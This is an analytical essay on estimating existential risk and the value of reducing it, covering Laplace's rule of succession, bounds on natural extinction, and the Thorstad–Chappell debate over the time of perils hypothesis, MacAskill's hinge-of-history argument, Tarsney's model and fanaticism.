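Estimates of future risk from base rates depend on where the record starts. Humanity has survived for about 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next century at about one in 3,000. If the record starts in 1945, when people began living with nuclear weapons, it contains only 81 safe years, and the same rule puts the chance at 100/182, or 55%.

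The answer therefore depends almost entirely on where the record starts:

| Start of the record | Safe years | Chance of catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Origin of our species | 300,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| First civilisations | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| Industrial Revolution | 250 | 28% |
| First nuclear weapons | 81 | 55% |
| Release of ChatGPT | 4 | 95% |

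Nobody should believe the last row. It shows that the rule gives alarming forecasts whenever the record is short, whatever has happened in it.

The reason is that the rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every yearly risk between 0 and 100% as equally likely. This prior implies a 50% chance that humanity won't survive the first year. Each safe year then makes high risks less credible. After 81 safe years, the credibility of a 10% yearly risk has fallen by a factor of about 5,000, but that of a 0.1% yearly risk has fallen by only 8%. The record therefore rules out the highest risks but barely helps distinguish between the lower ones. The uniform prior gave a 0.1% chance that the yearly risk was below 0.1%, and 81 safe years raise that chance to only about 8%.

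Other reasonable priors give different results. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on risks close to 0 or 100%. With that prior, the chance of surviving the next hundred years is 67% instead of 45%. The length of the periods also matters. If the rule gives even odds of catastrophe in the first century instead of the first year, the chance of survival is 64%.

MacAskill raised the problem of the start date in 2019, when Ord used Laplace's rule in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019). Ord suggested first estimating how long it would take for the event to have an even chance of happening, and using the rule only to update that estimate over time. For example, someone who in 1945 gave humanity even odds of lasting another thousand years would now put the risk for the next century at about 8%. This is a sensible way to use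 the rule, but the answer then depends mostly on the 1945 judgement rather than the base rate.

The long and short records also cover different dangers. The long one covers dangers that have always existed, such as volcanoes, while the short one covers nuclear war. Neither is much help in estimating the risk from engineered pandemics or advanced AI, which are new and make up most of Ord's total risk estimate.

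### The bound on natural extinction

Base rates work much better for natural risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the natural risk could be without making humanity's survival so far an incredible coincidence. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving t years is:

e^(−μt)

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes that our species has survived for 200,000 years, a cautious figure for its age. If the natural extinction risk were one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so the paper treats a risk that high as almost impossible. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and applying the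 same test to it gives a probable limit of one in 870,000 a year. That is about one in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century for all natural causes.

This method covers undiscovered natural dangers, since humanity has survived those too. It also avoids the uniform prior, because it only measures how unlikely the survival record would be at each level of risk.

But there may be a selection problem, because only a species that has survived can examine its own record. If it takes hundreds of thousands of years to develop science, every species with scientists will find a long record of survival, even if most species die out early. Humanity's record might then be evidence of luck rather than safety.

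Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, a species becomes able to study its past through one chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible. However rare that event is, correcting for the bias raises the limits on the yearly risk by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that develop science mostly do so unusually fast. For example, if species typically lasted only a thousand years and science typically took a million, the few that developed science would on average have done so after about a thousand years. Their scientists would find a much shorter record of survival than ours do.

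The bias can be severe if science always takes nearly the same very long time to develop, since no species could then develop it early. In the extreme case, where it always takes exactly 195,000 years, a species can infer nothing about the danger from having survived that long. The paper argues that this model is implausible because chance plays a part in almost all biological and cultural change. Its limits also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals and with how long other human species lasted.

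This bias is less of a worry for the years since 1945, because people who could ask about the risk of nuclear war already existed by then. Someone in 1945 who put the risk of extinction at 10% a year should have given humanity about a one in 5,000 chance of reaching 2026.

The paper stresses that the limits on natural risk don't carry over to dangers our ancestors never faced. These limits support one part of the time of perils hypothesis, that risk used to be very low, but they can't show whether it will be low again.

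### Rendall's case against a constant rate

Economists often allow for possible extinction by discounting the future at a constant rate. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1% a year. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall calculates that at this rate humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. He finds the figure for a century plausible but the others much too low.

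One of his objections is that nobody knows the rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (Ng 2016) recommends discounting future welfare by 0.01% a year or less, only to allow for the chance that it never comes about. Rendall points out that anyone who finds the two estimates equally credible should expect a long-run survival rate much closer to the one Ng's estimate implies.

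The chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.005% at Stern's rate and 37% at Ng's. If the two rates are equally likely to be correct, the chance is about 18%. A constant risk at their average, 0.055% a year, would leave a chance of only 0.4%.

| Years from now | Chance of survival at 0.1% a year | Chance of survival at 0.01% a year | Chance with even odds | Yearly risk that survivors should expect |
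|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.055% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.036% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 31% | 0.011% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 18% | 0.010% |

The expected risk falls because survival is evidence that the risk was low all along. If humanity is still here after 10,000 years, the odds in favour of Ng's rate will be about 8,000 to one. The actual risk stays constant in this example, and people only learn which of the two rates they were living with.

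Rendall is right that assuming a constant rate exaggerates the danger if people are unsure what the rate is. But Ng's rate is about 1% per century. If the two rates are equally likely, humanity's chance of surviving 100,000 years is about one in 44,000. To have a good chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a much lower rate or a real fall in risk.

Rendall thinks there is a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said the estimate was his subjective judgement and that he was fairly confident 0.5% was too low. He also quotes the researcher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. Beckstead's view is a reason to avoid extreme figures, but it isn't evidence for any particular figure.

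### Uncertainty about a constant risk

Another reader of Rendall's post was struck by how little attention academic critics of longtermism pay to uncertainty about which model is right. Uncertainty greatly increases the expected length of the future, but if risk is constant and every century has the same value, it adds nothing to the value of reducing this century's risk.

In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv whatever the level of risk r, so its expected value is also fv for someone unsure of r. A 10% cut is worth 0.1v.

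Multiplying the average reduction in risk by the average value of the future can greatly overstate the benefit of reducing risk. Suppose there are even odds that r is 20% per century and that it is 0.01%. The average risk is about 10%, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth seems to add about one percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving the century. If humanity survives, the expected value of this century and everything after it is 5v in the dangerous case and 10,000v in the safe case, or about 5,000v on average. Multiplying one percentage point by 5,000v gives 50v, which is 500 times the correct value of 0.1v.

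The mistake is to combine the danger of one possible world with the long future of the other. A 10% cut in risk adds two percentage points to the chance of survival in the dangerous world, where the future is short, but only a thousandth of a percentage point in the safe world, where the future is long. In the discussion of Thorstad's post, the reader who had listed the four paths passed on a friend's warning that people may take credit for both the many catastrophes they could prevent in a permanently dangerous world and the vast future of a permanently safe one.

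The result changes if later centuries are worth more. Suppose that value grows linearly, so that the nth century is worth n times as much as this one. The value of the future is then:

V[W] = v(1 − r) + 2v(1 − r)² + 3v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r²

Cutting this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r raises the chance of surviving the century by a proportion fr/(1 − r), and raises the value of the future by the same proportion:

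V[X] = fr/(1 − r) × v(1 − r)/r² = fv/r

The risk no longer cancels out. A 10% cut is worth 0.5v if r is 20% and 1,000v if r is 0.01%. If the two values of r are equally likely, the cut is worth about 500v. This follows from the model, though neither Thorstad nor his critics have argued it. It matters to their debate because a person could expect a 10% risk this century, expect no fall in risk, and still value a 10% cut at 500 centuries like ours.

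Almost all of that value comes from the safe world, so the result depends on two strong assumptions. The value of a century has to keep growing for about a million years, and the project has to cut the risk by a tenth even in the safe world. If the project instead guards against a danger that exists only in the dangerous world, such as a kind of AI that may turn out to be impossible to build, it is worth only half of 0.5v, or a quarter of the value of a century.

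### Risk that really declines

If the risk itself falls, a world that survives the present danger can have a long future, so cutting the risk now can be worth far more. The fall doesn't have to be as sudden as in Thorstad's model.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in an essay that a modest chance of a vast future is enough to make the stakes high. In a discussion of the essay, one commenter thought that this position required absurd confidence. To reach the distant future, humanity has to survive every century on the way, so the risk in almost all of those centuries has to be extremely low. Chappell replied that the risk could be one in 1,000 in the 50th century and halve every century after that. The commenter pointed out that it would then be about one in 10^18 by the 100th century, which still seemed wildly overconfident to them.

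The commenter later withdrew the objection. The risk doesn't have to halve every century, because it is enough for it to fall as 1/n, where n is the number of centuries. A risk of about one in 100 in the 100th century and one in a million in the millionth doesn't seem overconfident at all. The chance of surviving n centuries then also falls roughly as 1/n. To get the expected length of the future, one adds up these chances over all future centuries:

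1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This sum grows without limit, so the expected length of the future is infinite. The commenter still had doubts about letting small chances of high stakes guide decisions, but no longer thought that Chappell's view required overconfidence.

The commenter was right to withdraw the objection, but the infinite result is less impressive than it looks because the sum grows extremely slowly. The table compares two ways for risk to fall as 1/n from 20%. The comparison covers only the billion years Earth may remain habitable and gives every century the same value.

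| Risk in the nth century from now | First three centuries | Expected length of the future | Value of a 10% cut this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n + 4) | 20%, 17%, 14% | 58 centuries | 1.5v |
| 0.2/n | 20%, 10%, 7% | about 430,000 centuries | about 11,000v |

In the first row, the cut becomes very valuable only if humanity lasts far longer than a billion years. In the second row, risk falls faster at the start, and many more people survive the dangerous centuries. If value also grew linearly, a 10% cut would be worth about a million v even in the first row. So a gradual fall in risk can be enough for the longtermist only if risk drops quickly at first or later centuries are worth much more than ours.

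Laplace's rule can't show that such a fall will happen. The rule also gives forecasts that decline as 1/n, but only because survivors learn that their constant risk was lower than they had feared. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and has seen three safe centuries will forecast 20%, then 17%, then 14%, exactly as in the first row. If the risk is constant but unknown, a 10% cut is worth 0.1v. If the risk itself is falling, the same cut is worth 1.5v over a billion years, and an infinite amount if there is no time limit. The value of reducing risk therefore depends on why the forecasts improve, as well as on the forecasts themselves.

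### Whether now is an unusually influential time

MacAskill has used a prior to question whether people alive today have unusual influence over the future. Many who believe in the time of perils think people today do have such influence, because a vast future may depend on getting through the present danger. In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris 2020), a podcast interview, he separated the claim that a very short period settles almost everything about the future from the claim that this period is now. He considered the combination extraordinary and thought people should doubt it unless they had very strong arguments for it.

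MacAskill (2020) sets out the argument in detail in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, which examines the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. The title comes from Parfit, who wrote that we live during the hinge of history. MacAskill measures a person's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later.

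His prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, which is that we should each reason as if we were a random member of everyone who ever lives. There are about 5.4 million people in Scotland, so before looking at any evidence, a Scot should put the chance of being among the hundred funniest at 100 in 5.4 million. By the same reasoning, if a trillion trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

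Strong evidence can overcome a low prior, but MacAskill doubts that the evidence here is strong enough. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten requires evidence that favours the claim by a factor of more than ten million. A medical trial whose result is barely statistically significant may give a factor of about three. The arguments for a time of perils are informal and mostly concern events that haven't happened yet.

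He also finds the claim "fishy", meaning that it could plausibly seem true for some reason other than being true. Any particular order of cards is very unlikely, but if a shuffled pack comes out in perfect order, it probably wasn't shuffled properly. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most important time in history may have reasoned badly. Events around them are more vivid than events in other centuries, and people who want more work on existential risk have a motive to exaggerate it. Li Si, a philosopher in ancient China, urged his ruler to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

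MacAskill's argument is weaker against the time of perils hypothesis itself, and he says it isn't clear that the hypothesis has the same extreme implication. The present could be dangerous without being the time when people can do the most about the danger. The next few centuries might also be as influential as this one.

Ord's main objection is to the prior. He thinks the chance of a decisive event, such as extinction or a permanent takeover, should be higher in early centuries because such an event can happen only once. Laplace's rule, applied to 2,000 centuries of human history, gives about a one in 2,000 chance of such an event in the next century. Ord would rather count people than centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about one in 20. He adds that MacAskill's prior seems to almost completely rule out extinction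 in the next century, whatever the evidence, which he also finds fishy.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives silly answers to similar questions. The first person would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. This is a good reply for events such as extinction. But it shows only that a decisive event may come soon, and people today may be unable to influence it.

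A more basic objection, from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, is that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a huge number of people will live after us. If we knew that, preventing extinction now would not be urgent. Parfit thought the present was critical because humanity might not survive it. The claim should therefore be that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a serious chance that humanity soon dies out.

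This greatly raises the prior. Let N be the number of people still to live, in millions. The prior chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is the last, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential, so this possibility alone contributes 10% of 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, to the prior. That is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

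Mogensen's correction removes the main reason for finding it incredible that the present is dangerous. It does less to support the claim that a long, safe future will follow. Nearly all of the added probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out soon, where we are influential only because there are so few people to compare us with. If a trillion trillion people do follow us, the self-sampling assumption still makes it extremely unlikely that we are among the million most influential.

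But we aren't random members of that population, because we know we live early. MacAskill accepts that this matters. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can reach everyone else, and its economy is growing unusually fast. Even 2% growth a year can't last for 10,000 years, because the economy would then be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. So if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the roughly 10,000 years around the present. If that chance is spread evenly over the hundred centuries, ours has a 0.1% chance, which is low but far above one in a million trillion. In the 2019 post, MacAskill's own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%.

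MacAskill has since moved away from this way of reasoning. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that people who studied how particular changes worked had made better predictions than people who assumed that long-run trends would continue. His examples were the spread of Covid, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. As a reason to think that the next five or ten years are special, he said that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He admitted that he had compared the predictions only informally and that superforecasters didn't share many of his views. Because the predictions he cited looked only a few years ahead, they support his claim that great changes are near but don't test whether anyone can forecast existential risk centuries from now.

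## Who must prove what, and whether a small chance is enough

Nobody can test forecasts about existential risk in future centuries, so any credence in the time of perils hypothesis will rest partly on judgement. In his 2025 essay, Chappell argues that longtermists need only a small credence in it, because a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high even if the stakes are otherwise low. A critic would then have to show that the hypothesis is extremely unlikely, which is much harder than showing that it is probably false.

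### What a small credence is worth

A project's expected value is the sum of its values in each possible case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. Suppose existential risk is 20% per century for two centuries and may then fall to Shulman's one in a million. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000v if it does fall and 0.1v if risk never falls.

| Credence in the fall | Value from the possible fall | Total value of the cut |
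|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16,000v | 16,000v |
| 10% | 1,600v | 1,600v |
| 1% | 160v | 160v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16v | 16v |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.16v | 0.26v |
| 1 in a million | 0.016v | 0.12v |

Chappell is right that a 1% chance of a sharp fall in risk would be plenty. But if the chance is below about one in 160,000, the possibility of that fall adds less than the 0.1v that the cut is worth without it.

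Whether a small credence is enough also depends on what else the money could do. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reworks an estimate by the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the existential risk from biology by 1%. Their highest estimates of that risk were 0.5% to 2% per century. Thorstad finds that the programme would cost $250 to $1,000 per year of life saved if total existential risk stays at 20% per century and the programme lowers risk only in this century. The best global health charities do better, at about $100 per year of life saved.

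A small chance that total risk falls to one in a million after two centuries can be enough for the programme to match the charities, but only if the programme removes enough risk. With ten billion people alive at a time, as Thorstad assumes, it needs a credence in that fall of about one in 107,000 if the biological risk is 2%, and about one in 18,000 if it is 0.5%. At a credence of 1%, it costs between 16 and 62 cents per year of life. But on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate of the biological risk, about one in 600,000 per century, the programme would need a credence of about 20% to match the charities.

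Growth in value lowers the credence needed. This table shows how likely the fall has to be for it to make a 10% cut in total risk worth a hundred centuries like ours:

| Value of later centuries | Risk falls to 1% per century | Risk falls to 0.01% | Risk falls to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | impossible | 62% | 1 in 160 |
| Linear growth | 62% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 160 million |
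| Quadratic growth | 1 in 320 | 1 in 320 million | 1 in 320 trillion |

The lower rows look very favourable to the longtermist, but the probability they require is for the growth and the fall together. In the last column, the growth would have to continue for about a hundred million years. If someone gives the fall a 1% chance, and such growth a one in a million chance if the fall happens, their probability for both is one in 100 million. That is still slightly higher than the linear row requires.

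### The wording of Thorstad's papers

Thorstad calls the hypothesis "probably false" in his 2022 paper and "not well supported" in his 2023 paper, *High risk, low reward*. In both, he calls the arguments for it "inconclusive". He concludes in the 2022 paper that pessimism "may tell against" the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk, and in the 2023 paper that reducing it may be valuable, "but perhaps not astronomically so". He doesn't assign the hypothesis a probability in either paper or work out what a small probability would be worth.

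Chappell thinks this leaves out the step that matters most. Someone who gives the fall a 40% chance agrees that it probably won't happen, but in the example above they should still value the cut at 6,400v. Thorstad hedges his conclusions with "may" and "perhaps", so they are not mistaken, but a reader could easily think that an unlikely fall doesn't help the longtermist.

Thorstad later explained in an online discussion that he writes differently for academic readers. They already know that uncertainty matters, and some of them don't accept expected value theory. He had not given adequate grounds for a particular probability, so he left readers to choose their own. This is a good reason not to publish a number, but he could have stated how low the probability must be for his conclusion to hold. That threshold is easy to calculate from the formula in his paper.

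### Thorstad's answer

In a December 2025 blog post replying to Chappell and others, Thorstad describes what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". Defenders of a bold claim make this move when a critic argues that the claim is implausible and poorly supported. They offer no substantial new evidence, but say that the claim deserves some non-negligible probability and that this is all they need.

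Thorstad thinks the hypothesis looks more modest than it is, because the versions that support very high values combine four claims: risk is startlingly high now, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years. He doesn't find it obvious that the probability of all four together is near 1%, or even near 10^−5 or 10^−15.

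The list is a fair summary of what the longtermist needs, but four bold claims don't automatically have a tiny joint probability. If each had a 10% chance given the ones before it, their joint probability would be one in 10,000. To reach 10^−15, the average chance would have to be about one in 5,600. The claims also support each other. Whatever could cut risk by five orders of magnitude, such as a treaty that AI enforces, might well last. And in a debate with pessimists, both sides already accept the first claim.

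*Three mistakes* gives another way to see how bold the fourth claim is. Thorstad points out that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a constant risk of only about two in a million per century. This is a useful warning to anyone who thinks a tiny chance of a vast future is a modest assumption, but it applies only if people know the risk. Someone who is unsure could reach the same one in 100 million by giving that much credence to a world with almost no risk and treating every other world as doomed.

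Thorstad also argues that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. Pascal's Wager is the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Critics reply that some other possible god might punish believers. Thorstad's example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would readily give it a probability below 10^−100. In another example, a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. Thorstad says the sensible response to such a scenario is to argue that it's implausible, rather than to offer a pleasant scenario that cancels it out.

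He adds that detailed claims about the far future normally have low probabilities. There are countless such claims, and most must be very improbable because at most one of any set of competing claims can be true. He concludes that anyone who gives such a claim more than a trivial probability must justify doing so.

But a claim's probability depends on how specific it is. It is very unlikely that risk will fall because a world government bans engineered pathogens in 2140, but the claim that risk will fall to a low level and stay there covers every way that could happen. If there were a hundred ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and at most one of them could occur, the chance of a fall would be 1%. Thorstad's point about competing claims is therefore much stronger against each specific story about the fall than against the general claim that risk will fall.

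### Paying for each small chance

Thorstad's last objection concerns longtermists' repeated appeals to small chances. Longtermists say that their best projects are many orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. In his book manuscript *Beyond longtermism*, Thorstad pursues a strategy of "shedding zeroes", in which he offers a series of objections that each remove some of those orders of magnitude, rather than looking for one decisive refutation.

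Suppose a longtermist defends the fall by giving it a 1% chance, and also gives a 1% chance to each of two other claims that the project's value depends on, such as that people can predict what the project will do. If the three are independent, the 16,000v in the first example becomes 160v, then 1.6v, then 0.016v. The possible fall then adds less than the 0.1v that the project is worth without it.

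A larger starting value allows more appeals to small chances. One blogger whom Thorstad quotes supposes a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, a number the blogger attributes to Bostrom. A project that lowered existential risk by one part in 10^20 would then save 10^28 lives in expectation. Twelve further appeals to a 1% chance would remove 24 zeros and still leave 10,000 lives. But the chance that the project saves those people would be about one in 10^48, and few people would base a decision on a chance that small.

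Thorstad's objection is strong against longtermists who start with a moderate value, and against those who start with an enormous value but refuse to act on tiny probabilities. It is weaker against those who accept both enormous values and tiny probabilities, because they can still think a very small chance is worth acting on.

### Chappell's rejoinder

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the probability of a fall is negligible. He was warning against what he calls the "best model fallacy", which is picking the most plausible model of the future and calculating expected value from that model alone.

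He also thinks the rival scenarios are far less credible than the time of perils. His essay had already made an exception for cases where an opposite possibility cancels out the high stakes, so Thorstad's carols example doesn't refute it. Someone who really believed that such a scenario was as likely as the fall in risk would have to settle that disagreement before deciding whether to reduce existential risk.

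Another participant gave good reasons for treating the two differently. The time of carols is far more specific, and nobody has argued for it. Most importantly, people want to avoid disasters and will probably keep trying to, perhaps for millions of years, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. The wish for safety makes a safe future more likely than an arbitrary, made-up one, though it doesn't show that people will achieve it.

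Other readers objected that one large term doesn't determine an expected value, because many moderate terms of the opposite sign can together outweigh it. A bell curve centred on zero, for example, includes large positive values but still averages zero. Chappell's principle therefore works only if surviving is more likely to lead to a very good future than to an equally bad one. He believes that it is, but this doesn't follow from the definition of expected value.

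A different reader accepted that a long, safe future might be plausible but doubted that anyone could make it more likely, because a project that seems to prevent extinction might only postpone it. With ten billion people alive, a delay of one second adds 317 years of human life. The reader expected a project's effect on the probability of a future to shrink faster than the value of that future grows. Chappell answered that some projects might delay extinction for a very long time, and that those possibilities account for nearly all the expected value.

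The model also assumes that cutting this century's risk leaves later risks unchanged, so any cut makes a safe future more likely. It therefore overstates the value of a project that saves humanity only in worlds where a similar disaster follows soon afterwards. Someone who sees a 50% chance that risk will fall sharply could still reject such a project for this reason.

The same reader warned about spreading credence over several models. Suppose someone asks seven-year-olds which power of distance governs gravity, and 60% choose the correct answer, −2, while 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200. The weighted average is −45.2, which is absurd. The children's answers should get almost no weight, because the children have no idea. Similarly, a model of the future shouldn't get 1% credence just because somebody has proposed it.

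By the end, Chappell and Thorstad agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how likely a sharp fall in existential risk is. Chappell finds Shulman's reasons fairly plausible and thinks the probability is more than negligible. Thorstad thinks the default probability is trivial and that nobody has given enough evidence to raise it. The $250 billion programme breaks even at a credence of roughly one in 100,000, so it would be worthwhile at the 1% in Chappell's illustration but not at the 10^−15 that Thorstad is willing to consider.

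### Tarsney's model

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests whether longtermism can survive very cautious assumptions. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a public health programme in poor countries, which produces about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on work to reduce existential risk. Tarsney counts only the benefits from that work that come at least a thousand years from now.

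The benefits depend on three things:

- p is the amount by which the money raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.
- V(t) is the value of having a civilisation in year t after that.
- r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the project's effect, such as a later catastrophe that would have happened anyway.

The expected value of the project is p multiplied by the sum of V(t)e^(−rt) over all later years. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect by year t. A new civilisation that arose after humanity died out and took its place could also cancel the effect.

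Tarsney sets p very low. If everyone worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, Tarsney assumes, they would raise humanity's chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14. In one version of the model, people stay on Earth and value stays constant. In the other, they spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star, so value grows roughly with the cube of time. The table shows how many times as much good the project does as the health programme:

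| Yearly rate of cancelling events | People settle space | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If people settle space, the project is the better choice when the rate is below about 1.3% per century, a far less demanding threshold than Shulman's one in a million. If they stay on Earth, the rate must be below about one in 800,000 per century, which is almost as low as Shulman's figure. Tarsney calls the time of perils hypothesis plausible but highly speculative and keeps the rate constant, though the thousand years before the count begins leave time for a perilous period to end.

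Nobody knows the long-run rate, so Tarsney considers what follows if favourable assumptions have even a small chance of being true. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that people settle space and, if they do, a one in 1,000 chance that the rate is no more than one in a million a year. This joint chance of one in a million is enough by itself to make the project at least 47 times as good as the health programme. Tarsney then adds a 1% chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light, and a one in a million chance that they use whole stars to power vast numbers of happy simulated minds. With these additions, the project is at least 160 billion times as good as the health programme.

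In the Simple Model, uncertainty about a constant risk added nothing to the value of a 10% cut. It adds a great deal here because Tarsney holds p fixed, however safe the long-run future turns out to be. That assumption is slightly too generous. If the yearly risk were already one in a million, humanity would have only a 0.1% chance of dying out in the next thousand years, and no effort could raise its chance of survival by a whole percentage point. Limiting the possible gain to 0.1 percentage points would reduce the factor of 47 to about five, so the project would still be the better choice.

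Tarsney concludes that longtermism can survive this challenge, at least for people who maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views, nearly all of the project's advantage depends on assumptions with a joint probability of around 10^−18 or less. One reviewer thought the chance of the fastest space travel or of the simulated minds might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney considers this overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't prove it wrong.

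### Fanaticism

Fanaticism means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Suppose someone can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one in 10^20 chance of saving 10^30 lives. The gamble has the higher expected value, at ten billion lives, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people think taking it would be wrong.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad notes that the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, recommended a threshold of about 10^−5. The mathematician Émile Borel chose 10^−6, and the philosopher Bradley Monton chose 5 × 10^−16.

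In the first example, if the hypothesis is true, a 10% cut in risk has a 1.6% chance (80% of two percentage points) of making the difference between extinction and a safe future. With a 1% credence in the hypothesis, the chance is 1.6 in 10,000, which is above all three thresholds. With a credence of one in 100,000, the chance is 1.6 in ten million, which would count only under Monton's rule. With a credence of 10^−15, the chance would be too small to count under any of the three rules.

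But nobody can buy a 10% cut alone. In Tarsney's example, $1 million raises humanity's chance of survival by 2 × 10^−14. Multiplying that by a 1% credence in the fall gives 2 × 10^−16, which is below even Monton's threshold. The combined effect of enough donors could be well above it. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue that longtermism isn't fanatical for society as a whole. They think there is at least a one in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. People already wear helmets and seat belts to guard against a one in a million risk of death, which is a smaller chance.

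Thorstad accepts that the chance of success may be well above Monton's threshold, especially if we count many donations together. But he worries that the overall chance may drop below it when a longtermist also relies on small chances of a time of perils, very high present risk and the right moral theory. The fall in existential risk matters here because preventing a catastrophe has enormous value only if a long future follows.

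Small credences cause a similar problem for people who think morality includes more than producing the best results. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such people should still choose a project that is close to the best when the stakes are very high, the project violates nobody's rights and the personal sacrifice is small. Their argument requires the project to be much better than the alternatives. If a small credence makes reducing existential risk only twice as good as fighting malaria, that might be enough for someone who maximises expected value, but it wouldn't justify neglecting a serious duty to people alive today.

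### The burden of proof

In a debate, whoever makes a claim should usually give reasons for it. If a longtermist says that risk will fall but offers only weak arguments, others may refuse to believe it. That doesn't mean they should act as if there were no chance of a fall. People insure their houses, for example, without proof that there will be a fire.

In an earlier post, *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell says he would put the chance of a catastrophic failure at a nuclear power plant during his lifetime below one in 1,000, but would still want the plant to employ safety engineers. Similarly, he leans towards an existential risk of about 1% this century, though he admits he can't defend the number robustly, and he wants society to spend some of its resources on the problem but nowhere near all of them.

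The comparison with insurance supports acting on small probabilities but doesn't show how to estimate them. Insurers have records of millions of houses, but nobody has a record of a civilisation that became safe. Chappell offers two reasons to take the fall seriously, though he calls both speculative. People might spread so far across the stars that no disaster could reach them all, and aligned AI might improve protection more than it improves weapons. He also thinks the most likely outcome is that risk is already low and stays low, in which case there is no fall. If the risk in each of the next two centuries were 1% instead of 20%, and then fell to one in a million, a 10% cut would be worth about 990v. With only a 1% credence in that fall, the cut would be worth about 10v.

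Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with those who give the hypothesis a non-trivial probability. Chappell objects that this treats Thorstad's starting point as correct by default. He thinks anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer an argument, whichever side they are on. Chappell is right, because a credence of 10^−15 is as much a claim about the future as a credence of 1%. It also requires far more confidence, since someone who holds it has to be almost certain that no cause, proposed or unknown, will work.

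Thorstad's demand for evidence is more reasonable when longtermists ask for money. A donor who funds work on existential risk gives up a well-tested alternative, such as saving a life from malaria for about $5,000. She needs a reason to put the probability that risk will fall at 1% rather than one in a million, though she doesn't need proof that it will.

### If risk never falls

Even if we entirely reject the claim that existential risk will fall sharply, reducing the risk would still benefit people alive now. Thorstad accepts that these benefits may be enough to justify some work on existential risk, and Chappell makes the same point in a footnote.

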